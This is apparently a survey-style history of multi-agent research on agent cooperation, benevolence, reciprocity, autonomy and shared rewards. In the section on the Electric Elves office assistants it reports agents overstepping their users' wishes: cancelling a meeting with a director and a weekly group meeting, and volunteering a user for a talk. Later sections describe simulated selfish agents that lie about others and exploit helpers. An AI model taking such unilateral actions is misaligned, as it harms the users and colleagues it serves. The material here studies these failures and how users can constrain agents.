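In the main experiments, twelve simulated agents worked together for 52 weeks. Each week they had 400 tasks, worth between 5 and 100, and received 250 to 350 outside offers that were worth more on average. If an agent defaulted, all twelve shared the cost, which was higher if no other agent was free to take over. The scheduler gave less valuable tasks to agents that had defaulted often. Glass and Grosz averaged the results of 30 runs for each setting and left out the first ten weeks, which were used only to establish the agents' reputations.

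Agents with a higher weight on brownie points defaulted less, and the group earned more from its own tasks. Total income, which includes the outside offers, was highest at a weight of 0.3, though the difference from neighbouring weights was within the margin of error. Glass and Grosz had expected it to rise with the weight and peak near 1. At weights above 0.3, the agents turned down offers that were worth more than all the costs of defaulting.

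Even moderate concern was beneficial only when the agents had ten tasks in every time slot, the densest schedule tried. With fewer tasks, total income seemed to be highest when the weight on social concern was 0, and roughly level over a wide range of weights above that. Glass and Grosz still advised against 0, because agents without any social concern broke so many promises that the group's own work suffered. That is a good reason if the designer cares about the work itself and not only about the agents' total income.

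Grosz and colleagues repeated the test with sixty agents and fewer outside offers per agent, and tried two ways of penalizing defaults. The first, used in the earlier test, gave unreliable agents less valuable tasks. The second assigned tasks at random but cut each agent's pay according to its own record and the group's.

| Experiment | Treatment of defaults | Weight on brownie points with the highest total or average income |
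|---|---|---|
| Glass and Grosz, densest schedule | Less valuable tasks | 0.3 |
| Glass and Grosz, lighter schedules | Less valuable tasks | 0 |
| Grosz and colleagues | Less valuable tasks | 0.1 |
| Grosz and colleagues | Reduced pay | 0 |

An agent can predict a pay cut from its own behaviour alone, but if its future tasks depend on its ranking, it also has to guess how often the other agents will default. Grosz and colleagues concluded that social concern can help when agents are very uncertain about their future tasks and offers. On this evidence, brownie points mainly made up for poor forecasts, and agents earned most without them when the group's penalties were easy to predict.

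Grosz and colleagues also mixed agents with and without brownie points, using the policy of less valuable tasks. They had predicted that the agents with brownie points would earn more in mixed groups. Instead, the agents without them earned slightly more, because they kept all of each outside offer and shared the cost of leaving with everyone else. Yet both kinds earned more as the number of agents with brownie points rose, and a group in which every agent had them did better than a group in which none did. The researchers argued that the free riders gained so little that designers would have little incentive to build them. That is plausible for the settings they tried, but it depends on the gain staying small.

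Agents that knew the collaboration would end in week 52 defaulted on their commitments nearly three times as often in the last week as agents that did not know when it would end, since a bad reputation could no longer do them much harm. Glass and Grosz recommended that designers not tell agents how long a team will last. Giving brownie points more weight also reduced defaults in the final weeks.

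Glass and Grosz distinguished this social consciousness from benevolence, which they took to mean helping other agents and raising their utility. An agent with brownie points keeps its promises to the team, whether or not a particular teammate needs help, and also considers its own gain. It would earn no points for clearing a carton from a corridor unless the team had given it that task.

### Protecting users from their own assistants

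An agent can keep every promise to its teammates and still harm its user. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington raised this problem in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). The title refers to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must put protecting people above obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni asked how to define harm precisely enough for a program to avoid it, how the program could do so without endless computation, what it should do when its goals conflict with safety, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, a concern that is now part of alignment research.

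Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction that a user could add to any goal. The first, "dont-disturb", names a condition that the agent must not change from true to false. The second, "restore", names a condition that the agent may make false while it works but must make true again by the time it finishes. They showed how a planning program could check its steps against these instructions before acting.

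Suppose a user asks a program to free some disk space. Deleting her unfinished book would achieve the goal. If she has told the program not to disturb the condition that every file is on either the disk or a backup tape, it can delete only files that are already on tape or that it copies there first. If she has also told it to restore the compression of her files, it may unpack an archive to look inside but must compress it again afterwards.

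These instructions make a program careful but not benevolent. The program in the example does not have to make backups for a user who has not asked for them, or stop her from deleting the book herself. The instructions also protect only what somebody has thought to mention. A program without the information that an action will destroy a file cannot avoid the action for that reason.

David Pynadath and Tambe replied in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001). They drew on their experience with Electric Elves, a set of assistants that their research institute used in its daily work from 2000. Each assistant served one person. It rescheduled meetings if its user was running late, helped find speakers for research presentations and ordered meals. It had to decide when to act alone and when to ask its user, who might not answer in time.

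In an early version, the assistants learned from their users' past choices when to act alone, and the project's researchers recorded several failures. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from earlier examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after waiting for an answer that did not come. Another assistant put off a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time.

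The researchers then had the assistants plan with Markov decision processes, which let an agent compare the long-run value of actions whose results are uncertain. An assistant could now consider both the chance that its user would answer later and what the other people at the meeting would lose by waiting. But the plan with the highest expected value might still include an action that a user would never accept. Pynadath and Tambe let users forbid or require particular actions or situations. They changed the usual planning method to put these constraints ahead of expected value, and proved that the new method does so correctly. For instance, a user could forbid the assistant to cancel any meeting with the director, even if it was confident that cancelling was best. The proof applies to the assistant's model of the office, so the constraints may fail where that model is wrong.

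Researchers mostly wrote about care for other agents and care for users separately. Glass and Grosz set their experiments among people and programs that maintain computers, where a careless program could easily destroy somebody's files, but they measured only broken promises and income and did not cite Weld and Etzioni. Weld and Etzioni considered one agent and its user, with no teammates. Tambe worked on both subjects, and his office assistants had duties to other agents and to users at the same time. The assistant that postponed a meeting almost fifty times was trying to help its own user, but it kept everyone else waiting.

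## Whether an autonomous agent should help, and when helping pays, 1991 to 2003

An agent on a team helps its teammates because it has committed to them. It has made no commitment to strangers, so its designer has to decide whether it should help them. In the 1990s, researchers argued about whether an agent that helps whenever asked can be autonomous. They also ran simulations to find out when helpful agents, or the groups they belong to, do better than selfish ones.

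### The case against agents that do as others ask

In their 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings counted autonomy among the four basic properties of an agent. They then listed four more attributes that researchers sometimes discussed, including benevolence:

| Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Mobility | The agent can move around an electronic network |
| Veracity | It never knowingly communicates false information |
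| Benevolence | Its goals do not conflict with those of other agents, and it always tries to do what they ask |
| Rationality | It acts to achieve its goals and not to prevent them, as far as its beliefs allow |

An autonomous agent has some control over its own actions, and an agent that always tries to do what others ask seems to give them that control. Mohamed and Huhns quote a 1997 paper in which Wooldridge, Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck concluded that such an agent is not autonomous.

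Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, had already set out much of the reasoning. They call anything that serves a goal an "agent". A cup on a table is only an object, but when someone pours coffee into it, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. A robot that rivets panels is an agent in the same way. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals. A motivation such as greed, for example, may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

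From these definitions, the argument against compliance runs as follows:

1. An autonomous agent generates its own goals.
2. It generates them from its motivations, and picks the goals that serve those motivations best.
3. It therefore adopts another agent's goal only if no other goal it knows of would serve its motivations better.
4. An agent that does whatever others ask adopts their goals without making this comparison.
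5. Such an agent is therefore not autonomous when it helps.

In the formal model, a function assigns each set of goals a number for its effect on the agent's motivations. An autonomous agent accepts a request only if no other set of goals has a higher number. Suppose another robot asks a delivery robot with a low battery to clear away a carton. If recharging has a value of 8 and clearing the carton has a value of 3, an autonomous robot refuses and recharges. A compliant robot clears the carton and may run out of power on the way back.

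The argument rules out compliance but not every kind of benevolence. Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to adopt goals, so a robot could have a preference that other robots deliver on time. Clearing the carton might then serve its motivations better than anything else it could do. Mohamed and Huhns cite a 1996 paper in which d'Inverno and Luck went further and held that an autonomous agent would be strictly selfish. This follows only if motivations cannot include concern for others, but the 1995 definition allows them to.

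The conclusion also depends on what autonomy is. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe contrast their own view with one that allows degrees, which they illustrate with work by Barber and Martin. On the graded view, an agent has full autonomy over a decision it makes alone, less if it shares the decision, and none if it only takes orders. A robot that grants one request a day would then lose its autonomy only for that errand. For Luck and colleagues, an agent either can or cannot generate its own goals, and depending on others does not take away this ability. A robot that plans its own deliveries but also grants every request generates some of its own goals, so the argument shows at most that its errands are not autonomous acts.

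### Goal adoption and the filter on influence

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, and his colleague Rosaria Conte asked how one agent comes to pursue another's goal. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of their 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*, defines agent *x* as adopting agent *y*'s goal if *x* wants *y* to achieve it for as long as *x* believes that *y* wants to achieve it. If a robot is clearing a carton because it has adopted another robot's goal, and the other robot turns back, the first can stop because the other no longer has that goal.

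Castelfranchi distinguished three kinds of goal adoption in a 1992 paper, which Mohamed and Huhns summarise. In their example of the instrumental kind, people feed chickens, which helps the chickens grow, in order to have more to eat. The three kinds might look like this in a corridor that rival delivery robots share:

| Kind of adoption | Reason for adopting the other's goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
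| Terminal | No advantage to the agent itself | A robot clears a carton so that a rival can pass, and gains nothing |
| Instrumental | A means to one of the agent's own goals | A robot clears a carton because the rival will hold a door open for it |
| Cooperative | Both agents have the goal | Two robots clear a carton that blocks them both |

Castelfranchi equated terminal adoption with benevolence. He objected to "universally and genetically benevolent agents", which he considered neither autonomous nor rational, and wanted an agent to adopt another's goal only when the agent itself would benefit. In an earlier paper with Maria Miceli and Conte, he had argued that agents waste their resources when they help for nothing in return.

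This position follows directly from his view of autonomy. For Conte and Castelfranchi, an autonomous agent takes on a new goal only as a means to a goal it already has. Their definition therefore rules out terminal adoption, which is not a means to anything, regardless of what such help might achieve. A designer could avoid the difficulty by giving an agent the standing goal that others do well, because each favour would then be a means to that goal.

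In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) described how an agent could stay in control of its goals. He distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent pursues a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns whose goals it pursues. A robot that plans its own route to an address its firm chose has executive autonomy but little motivational autonomy. He proposed a "double filter" to protect an agent's beliefs and goals from influence.

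Suppose robot B wants robot A to clear a carton. B reports the carton, and A first considers whether the report is relevant and credible. B cannot use promises or threats to make A believe the report, a principle Castelfranchi named after the philosopher Blaise Pascal. B then offers to hold a door open in return. A adopts B's goal only if it believes that doing so will serve a goal of its own, so B can influence A's goals only through A's beliefs. A compliant robot has no filter on its goals, so a rival could keep it clearing cartons all day.

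Even with the filter, one agent can lead another to adopt a goal that is not in the second agent's interest, as *Bounded autonomy* points out. If A wrongly believes that B will hold the door, A clears the carton and gets nothing in return. Agents that need each other's help also cannot be wholly autonomous. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treats autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from particular others with respect to a particular goal and the resources that goal requires. For example, a robot might choose its own destinations and still depend on a rival to open a door.

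### Unasked help as an exercise of autonomy

Mohamed and Huhns replied that these critics were thinking of the wrong kind of act. A driver who stops to move a mattress off the road makes that decision alone, since no other driver has asked and nobody will punish the driver for driving past. They also found support in Conte and Castelfranchi's book, which describes a benevolent agent as one that adopts others' goals without being asked and even without their expecting it.

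This answers the objection to compliance, but by defining benevolence differently from most of the critics. It does not fully answer Castelfranchi's complaint about agents that are benevolent "genetically" (by design). The drivers in the simulator remove mattresses when they have time to spare because their programmers gave them a rule to do so. Other drivers do not control them, but they have no motivation from which they could have derived the rule themselves.

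Mohamed and Huhns also defended benevolence as rational. They argued that a benevolent agent expects no immediate reward but gains in the long run, because its society does better and its example may encourage others to help. Whether this gain is compatible with the fourth condition of their definition, that the help neither prevents nor advances the agent's current goal, depends on how long that goal lasts. If a driver's goal is to finish today's trip on time, moving the mattress off the road meets the condition, because the driver could have steered around it and any benefit comes on later trips. If the goal is to make good time on the same road every day for a year, moving a mattress that would still be there tomorrow does advance the goal, so the same act is no longer benevolent.

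If the driver moves the mattress because it expects to gain later, its help is instrumental, even though the reward is not immediate. If it expects no gain, the long-run benefit cannot be its reason for helping, although it could still be a designer's reason for building helpful drivers. The benefit is also uncertain. Mohamed and Huhns write that if a society is doing well, all its members must be doing well too. But a driver that is the only one to clear the road saves everyone else time and loses time itself. They accept elsewhere that benevolence can do harm when few agents practise it, and that it may not suit agents that compete for money or power.

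### Sen's rule for returning favours

Sandip Sen of the University of Tulsa started from agents with no inclination to help and looked for conditions in which helping would benefit them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown in the 1980s that self-interested players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma do well with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, thought this too crude for most dealings between agents, in which one agent loses something by helping and the other gains.

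In his example, A spends 5 minutes collecting B's photographs from a shop and then asks B for a lift to the airport, which will take B two hours. Under tit-for-tat, B agrees because A helped last time. A could then keep asking for lifts before B needs anything again, so B needs some way to compare the sizes of favours. But if every agent strictly helps only those who have already helped it, nobody ever does the first favour.

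Sen's solution was to make help a matter of probability. When another agent asks for a favour, an agent grants it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[(*c* − β*a* − *b*) / τ])

where *c* is the extra cost of the favour to the helper and *a* is the average cost of the helper's own tasks. The balance *b* is what the helper has saved through the other agent's favours minus what it has spent on favours in return. The constant β determines how costly a favour an agent is likely to do for a stranger, and τ determines how sharply the probability falls as the cost rises. Two agents that have never dealt with each other have a balance of 0, and each grants a favour of cost β*a* with probability one half, so some agents will take the first step.

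Sen tested the rule on agents that deliver packets from a depot to addresses on four straight roads, at distances of 1 to 3 units. A delivery costs an agent twice the distance. Carrying another agent's packet adds 1 unit of cost for each unit of distance the agent carries both packets, plus twice any distance it travels beyond its own address. Agents ask for help only from others at the depot who are about to take the same road, and only if the favour saves more than it costs.

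With Sen's settings of β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, suppose that all three distances are equally common. The average delivery then costs 4, so β*a* is 2. K is setting out for an address 3 units away, and L asks it to take a packet to an address 2 units along the same road. The favour costs K 2 units and saves L 4. K's willingness to do this favour depends on its past dealings with L:

| Past dealings | K's balance | Probability that K helps |
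|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| K has done L one such favour | −2 | 0.065 |
| K has done L two such favours | −4 | 0.005 |
| Each has done the other one such favour | 2 | 0.935 |

An agent that only takes can therefore expect very little help from K after the first favour, while one that repays K will nearly always get it. Once each has done the other a favour, both have a positive balance, because the agent receiving a favour gains more than the agent doing it loses.

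### Selfish, reciprocal and always-helpful couriers

Sen compared reciprocal agents, which used this rule, with "philanthropic" agents, which always help, "selfish" agents, which ask for help but never give it, and "individual" agents, which neither ask nor help. He ran each experiment on ten randomly generated sets of deliveries and measured the average cost per agent. When all the agents were of the same kind, the philanthropic agents did best and the individual agents worst. With 500 deliveries each, the philanthropic agents' costs were about a third lower than the individual agents'. The reciprocal agents did almost as well as the philanthropic ones, because they soon had good balances with one another and rarely refused to help.

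Sen then replaced up to half of a group of 100 reciprocal agents with selfish ones. Over 500 deliveries, the selfish agents did better than individual agents, because each could get some help from many partners before those partners stopped helping. They did worse than the reciprocal agents, which went on exchanging favours. When a quarter of the group was selfish and there were few deliveries, the selfish agents outperformed the reciprocal ones. The number of partners that selfish agents can exploit limits their gains, whereas the gains from exchanging favours keep growing with the number of deliveries.

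Always-helpful agents have no such protection, and selfish agents exploited them so easily in mixed groups that Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, left them out of his later experiments. Always helping is the most efficient policy for a group that one designer controls, but it is a poor choice for an agent that may meet selfish strangers.

Tit-for-tat agents had lower average costs than agents using Sen's rule, but by less than 5 percent. They also shared the work much less evenly in groups without selfish agents, because a tit-for-tat agent keeps helping a partner that helped it last time, no matter how much help it has already given in return. Sen doubted that such a group would last if some agents did most of the work and others benefited.

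He concluded that it is in every agent's interest to return favours. The experiments support this only under fairly favourable conditions. Favours always saved more effort than they took, and all agents measured effort in the same way. Agents could also recognise one another, so a selfish agent could not return under a new name to reset its balance to 0. The selfish agents never changed their behaviour, so the experiments did not test an exploiter that does small favours in order to ask for large ones.

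Paying for each favour would remove the need for a balance, but Sen argued that an assistant given a daily budget may spend it on searches that might prove useful and have nothing left for an urgent request. Unlike money, idle time cannot be saved for later, so an agent loses little by using it to build good relations.

### Rules that weigh the agent's interests against the group's

Nicholas Jennings and several colleagues proposed agents that consider the whole group, whether or not anyone helps them in return. *On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) quotes the Principle of Social Rationality from Jennings and Campos's 1997 paper. It allows a member of a responsible society to choose an action if the joint benefit to the member and the rest of the society is greater than the joint loss. In the same year, Jennings and Hogg turned the principle into a formula that adds up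 the gains and losses of the agent and the rest of the society. They also separated an action's expected individual utility from its expected social utility, so that a selfish agent could give more weight to individual utility and a social agent more to social utility.

In the corridor, clearing a carton takes a robot 5 extra units of time and saves each robot behind it 5. The principle therefore allows a robot to clear the carton only if at least two others are following. Suppose instead that the robot weights its own time by *w* and the others' time by 1 − *w*. With two robots behind it, it clears the carton if 10(1 − *w*) > 5*w*, that is, if *w* is below two thirds.

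In papers with Campos and Kalenka, Jennings used "benevolence" to mean complying with any request. A socially rational robot would refuse to clear the carton for a single follower, but a benevolent robot would clear it for anyone who asked.

A robot that follows the principle needs to know how much its action is worth to others and to measure everyone's gains on the same scale. It keeps no record of who has helped it, so it would go on clearing cartons for robots that never clear any. Sen's agents need to know only how much work each favour makes for them or saves them, but they may refuse a favour that would benefit the group when their balance with the other agent is low.

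David and colleagues objected to measuring social behaviour by utility because maximising it takes a great deal of computation and organisations often pursue goals that do not fit it well. For example, a large company may buy a newspaper at a loss for prestige. They proposed rules about goals instead. An agent may adopt another's goal if it depends on that agent for a goal of its own, or simply because it knows that one of its actions would achieve the other's goal. It may also perform an action because another agent wants it to. Because the rules only permit these choices, the agent still decides for itself.

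Under these rules an agent does not have to put a number on every outcome, but the rules do not help it choose between its own goal and somebody else's. David and colleagues assumed for the time being that agents do not conflict, and left conflict to a further set of rules. Their assumption brings back half of the benevolence assumption that critics attacked in 1985. They also reported no experiments on how agents would fare under their rules.

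### Moving boxes and mattresses

Mohamed and Huhns (1998), in *Benevolent Agents*, tested voluntary help with agents that carry boxes across a grid to a drop zone. If another box is in the way, a benevolent agent puts down its own box, moves the obstacle aside and continues. A non-benevolent agent steps to a random neighbouring cell. The following figures are the total moves needed to finish the job, averaged over three runs except in the first layout:

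| Layout | Non-benevolent agents | Benevolent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes block every way to the drop zone | never finish | 308 |
| Boxes obstruct the way without closing it | 577 | 435 |
| 21 boxes, 3 agents | 219 | 245 |
| 3 boxes, 21 agents | 142 | 140 |

Only the second layout gives real evidence that optional help saves moves, since its longest benevolent run took 472 moves and its shortest non-benevolent run took 544. In the third layout, the move counts for benevolent and non-benevolent runs overlap. In the last, no agent had to move an obstacle, so the difference is due to chance. Mohamed and Huhns acknowledged that the first layout does not fit the definition of benevolence, because agents have to move boxes to finish and benefit immediately from doing so. The totals also leave out the time spent handling boxes. In the second layout, benevolent agents picked up boxes 43 to 45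 times, compared with 31 for non-benevolent agents.

They later built a simulator called Mattress in the Road. Cars enter a road 32 units long with a probability of 25 percent in each clock cycle, and mattresses fall behind them with a probability of 10 percent. Removing a mattress takes 10 cycles and avoiding it takes 5, as with the cartons in the corridor. Each driver has a time limit, drawn at random between 32 and 96 cycles. Each simulation lasts 2,000 cycles, and the main measure is the average time cars take to travel the road.

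Mohamed and Huhns varied one factor at a time:

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Traffic, with all drivers benevolent or none | Benevolent drivers were faster at every density, but only slightly above 80 percent |
| Mattress probability, with all drivers benevolent or none | Benevolent drivers were faster up to 40 percent, and about equal above that |
| Share of benevolent drivers | Times improved sharply once more than 20 percent were benevolent, and changed little beyond 50 percent |

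As in the corridor, removing an obstacle saves the group time only if at least two others would have met it. This helps explain the result for high mattress probabilities. When mattresses fall often, a new one may land after only one car has benefited from the removal of the last. Drivers also use up their spare time sooner and stop helping.

A simple calculation shows why a minority of helpers can be enough. If a share *p* of drivers is benevolent and always has time to stop, an average of 1/*p* drivers reach each mattress, including the one that removes it. That driver loses 10 cycles and each of the others loses 5, so the average total delay per mattress is 5/*p* + 5 cycles. This is 55 cycles if 10 percent of drivers are benevolent, 30 if 20 percent are, 15 if half are and 10 if all are. The calculation ignores time limits, queues and new mattresses, but as in the simulation, the delay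 falls steeply at first and then levels off as the share of benevolent drivers rises.

From this result, Mohamed and Huhns concluded that only about half of the agents need to be benevolent. This makes sense for a designer who controls every car and wants the road to run smoothly. The conclusion is much less reassuring if each driver chooses for itself, because a driver who meets a mattress always saves 5 cycles by leaving it for someone else. The published averages combine helpful and unhelpful drivers, so they do not show how much longer the helpful ones took.

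The simulation also could not test the claim that helpers gain in the long run. Each car drives along the road once, so a driver can benefit from mattresses that others have removed but never from those it removes itself. The experimenters set the share of benevolent drivers and no driver can change its behaviour, so one driver's help cannot encourage others to help, and drivers cannot learn to wait for a helpful one to come along.

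The results are also preliminary because Mohamed and Huhns give no statistical tests or measures of variation, though they describe some differences as significant and others as not. They said a full statistical analysis was under way and left it to future papers.

### Estimating how helpful others are

Other simulations did include agents that take help without giving it. In 1996 Amedeo Cesta, Miceli and Paola Rizzo studied food-gathering agents, some of which helped whoever asked, while others only exploited the helpers. Mohamed and Huhns took the results as a sign that helpfulness is robust, and noted that the lack of a filter against exploiters did more damage than the exploiters themselves. Sen was less impressed, pointing out that unconditional helpers competed successfully only in very favourable surroundings and that exploiters could severely harm them in many others.

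To filter out exploiters, an agent needs to estimate how helpful each of the others is. In Sen's first experiments, an agent's balance with a partner gave only a rough estimate, and an agent in need of help asked the others in turn. In *Reciprocating with learned models* (Biswas and Sen, 1998), agents learned from each acceptance or refusal how likely a particular partner was to do a favour of a given cost, and asked only those whose predicted probability of helping was above 0.9.

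Agents that learned about their partners finished soonest when a request took between about 1/230 and 1/80 of the simulation's time unit. When requests took less time, agents did better by asking everyone, because the learning agents sometimes passed over a partner that would have helped. When requests took more time, agents did best by delivering everything themselves.

An agent that learns about others only from its own experience learns slowly, and a selfish agent can exploit each new partner until that partner learns that it is selfish. Sen therefore let reciprocal agents share their opinions of others, so that an agent could refuse a known exploiter's first request. But a selfish agent X may falsely tell Z that Y never helps, so that X looks better by comparison.

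Castelfranchi, Conte and Mario Paolucci had found a version of this problem among agents that compete for food. Some agents respected a norm against attacking others who were eating, while cheaters snatched the food. The cheaters did better until the respectful agents began to share opinions and stopped respecting the norm towards known cheaters. After that, the respectful agents did nearly as well. Sen objected that the respectful agents believed whatever others told them, so liars could easily mislead them. They also treated every violation as proof of bad character, although an agent may fail to help because it is busy or something has gone wrong.

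Sen's own agents learned how far to trust each source before they used its opinions. In the package-delivery task, this protected them against selfish agents that lied separately and against groups that lied together. It also greatly reduced the number of encounters needed before returning favours worked better than being selfish. Sen accepted that this number cannot fall to one. Agents that meet only once or a few times have no time to build a relationship, so selfishness remains the logical choice for a self-interested agent.

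## Cooperation through shared and modified rewards, 1998 to 2020

Sen's agents learned which partners to trust, but Sen wrote the rule they followed in granting favours. From the late 1990s, more researchers let agents learn the behaviour itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward defined by the designer, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that have brought it more reward. A designer who wanted helpful agents therefore no longer had to specify when an agent should help, but did have to decide whose success the reward should measure.

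### One reward for the whole team

The simplest design gives every agent the same reward. An agent then cannot raise its own reward without raising everyone else's, so the training signal builds in benevolence in the shared-goal sense. As in the early distributed problem solvers, no agent has a reason to lie or to refuse work, but the agents can still coordinate badly.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied such agents in repeated games. Each agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of the reward for each action *a*. When it takes the action and receives a reward *r*, it replaces the estimate with *Q*(*a*) + λ(*r* − *Q*(*a*)), where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far one result shifts the estimate. The agent chooses almost at random at first, then increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

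In an easy game, both agents get 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. They soon learned to match, and settled on each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. A harder game has three actions and a penalty for one kind of mismatch. With a penalty of 100, each cell gives the reward that both agents receive:

| | B's first action | B's second action | B's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
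| A's first action | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| A's second action | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A's third action | −100 | 0 | 10 |

While B is still choosing at random, A's first and third actions each earn an average of (10 + 0 − 100)/3, or −30. The second earns about 0.67, so A comes to favor it. B does the same, and they settle for 2 each when they could have had 10. Neither can then do better by changing its action alone. Claus and Boutilier found that the larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the two best outcomes.

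More information did not help much. Some of Claus and Boutilier's agents learned the value of every combination of actions and kept count of what their partner did. They could work out that a reward of 10 was available, but still got stuck at 2 because both would have had to switch actions at the same moment. Claus and Boutilier then had agents rate each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner matched it. That failed too, because these optimistic ratings did not help the agents choose between two equally good outcomes. In a small preliminary experiment, agents that also considered how likely the partner was to match reached a best outcome every time.

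### Acting on partial information

Real teams act over many steps, and each member usually sees only part of the situation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, defined a model for this called the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. It has five parts:

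- the states that the world can be in
- the actions open to each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all the agents do
- a single reward for the team, which depends on the state and on all the agents' actions
- the probability of each observation that each agent may make

An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might have made. Solving the problem means finding a policy for each agent so that the agents together earn the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots that push a box together. Exchanging messages takes time the robots could spend pushing, so a planner has to decide how each robot should act between messages, using only its own sensor readings.

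They proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with incomplete information, known exact methods take only exponential time.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent sees one square and picks a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent sees. The team loses a point if the two choices break the rules. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same plan, and that plan tiles the whole floor correctly. A short description can specify an enormous floor, so it is extremely hard to tell whether such a plan exists.

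The difficulty comes entirely from each agent having to act without the other's information. Builders of the Contract Net and the vehicle-monitoring network had encountered it in practice, and the proof showed that it remains however benevolent the agents are.

### Dividing the credit

Agents can also learn slowly from a shared reward, because in a large team one agent's contribution hardly changes the reward it receives. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2005 survey by Panait and Luke, describes how researchers tried to divide up the credit. Rewarding each agent only for its own work discourages laziness but gives it no reason to help the others. Suppose two foraging robots reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each is rewarded only for the items it delivers itself. Neither will let the other cross first, because waiting would delay its own deliveries.

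Experiments favoured different methods for different tasks. Tucker Balch found that individual rewards worked better for foraging and a shared reward worked better for robot soccer. Maja Mataric gave foraging robots small "vicarious" rewards whenever others were rewarded, and got better results by combining these with individual rewards and rewards for imitation. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer rewarded each agent by how much worse the team would have done without it. Clarke's tax uses a similar comparison to keep selfish voters honest, whereas Wolpert and Tumer used theirs to give willing agents a clearer signal.

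Because of these methods, Panait and Luke counted a learning system as cooperative if the experimenter designed it to encourage cooperation, even if the agents failed to cooperate. They did not require a shared reward. By this definition, the two robots at the bridge are cooperative agents, though neither is benevolent in any of the three senses.

### Helping partners one has never met

Agents that learn together can adapt to one another, but an agent may have to work with partners that somebody else built years earlier. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein (2010) challenged researchers to build an agent that could work well with such partners. Their example is a group of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. The strangers do not know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some do not share a language.

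Ad hoc teamwork keeps the assumption that Rosenschein had attacked in 1985, since the strangers' goals are "perfectly aligned", but it does not assume that they have prepared to work together. SharedPlans and STEAM rely on protocols or assumptions that all the members know they share, whereas an ad hoc agent may have teammates that do not recognise that they are on a team.

Stone and colleagues proposed comparing two such agents by randomly drawing a team that can do a given task adequately from a pool of agents, then removing one member. Each candidate takes the empty place in turn. After many draws, the candidate whose teams have the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The test measures how well an agent fits in with partners of varying ability, but not whether it can recognise a partner that is working against it.

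An agent may have to give up an immediate reward to help a less capable partner. Stone and Kraus studied a "teacher" and a "learner" that take turns pulling one of three levers. The teacher knows each lever's average payoff and can pull any of them, while the learner can pull only the two worse ones and always picks the one with the higher average payoff so far. Suppose the best lever always pays 5, the second pays 8 or 0 with equal chance, and the third always pays 1. The learner has seen the second lever pay 0 once and the third pay 1, so it will pull the third.

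If each agent has one turn left, the teacher can take 5 and leave the learner to take 1, for a total of 6. If the teacher pulls the second lever instead, it gets 4 on average. Half the time the lever pays 8, and the learner then switches to it and gets 4 on average. Otherwise the learner gets 1. The learner therefore averages 2.5, which brings the team's expected total to 6.5. The teacher does better for the team by demonstrating the second lever, even though the learner does not know it is being taught. Stone and colleagues studied two-player teams further in a 2013 article, *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*.

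### Separate rewards and longer games

Kraus argued in 1997 that researchers should also study agents whose interests partly conflict. In 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed Cooperative AI as a field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They still expected much research to deal with pure common interest, and asked for work on mixed motives to complement it.

By then, researchers at DeepMind had begun such work with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of actions. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected that payoff tables represent cooperation as a single move. In a real dilemma, an agent has to learn a course of behaviour, which can be more or less cooperative.

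They therefore sorted learned policies into cooperative and defecting ones, matched them against each other, and recorded the average payoffs. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state,

- *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*
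- *T* > *R* (greed), *P* > *S* (fear), or both

In one of their games, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the one that fired. After 40 million training steps, agents were more aggressive where apples grew back slowly or where agents stayed out of the game longer after being hit. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and each gets more if both are nearby when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

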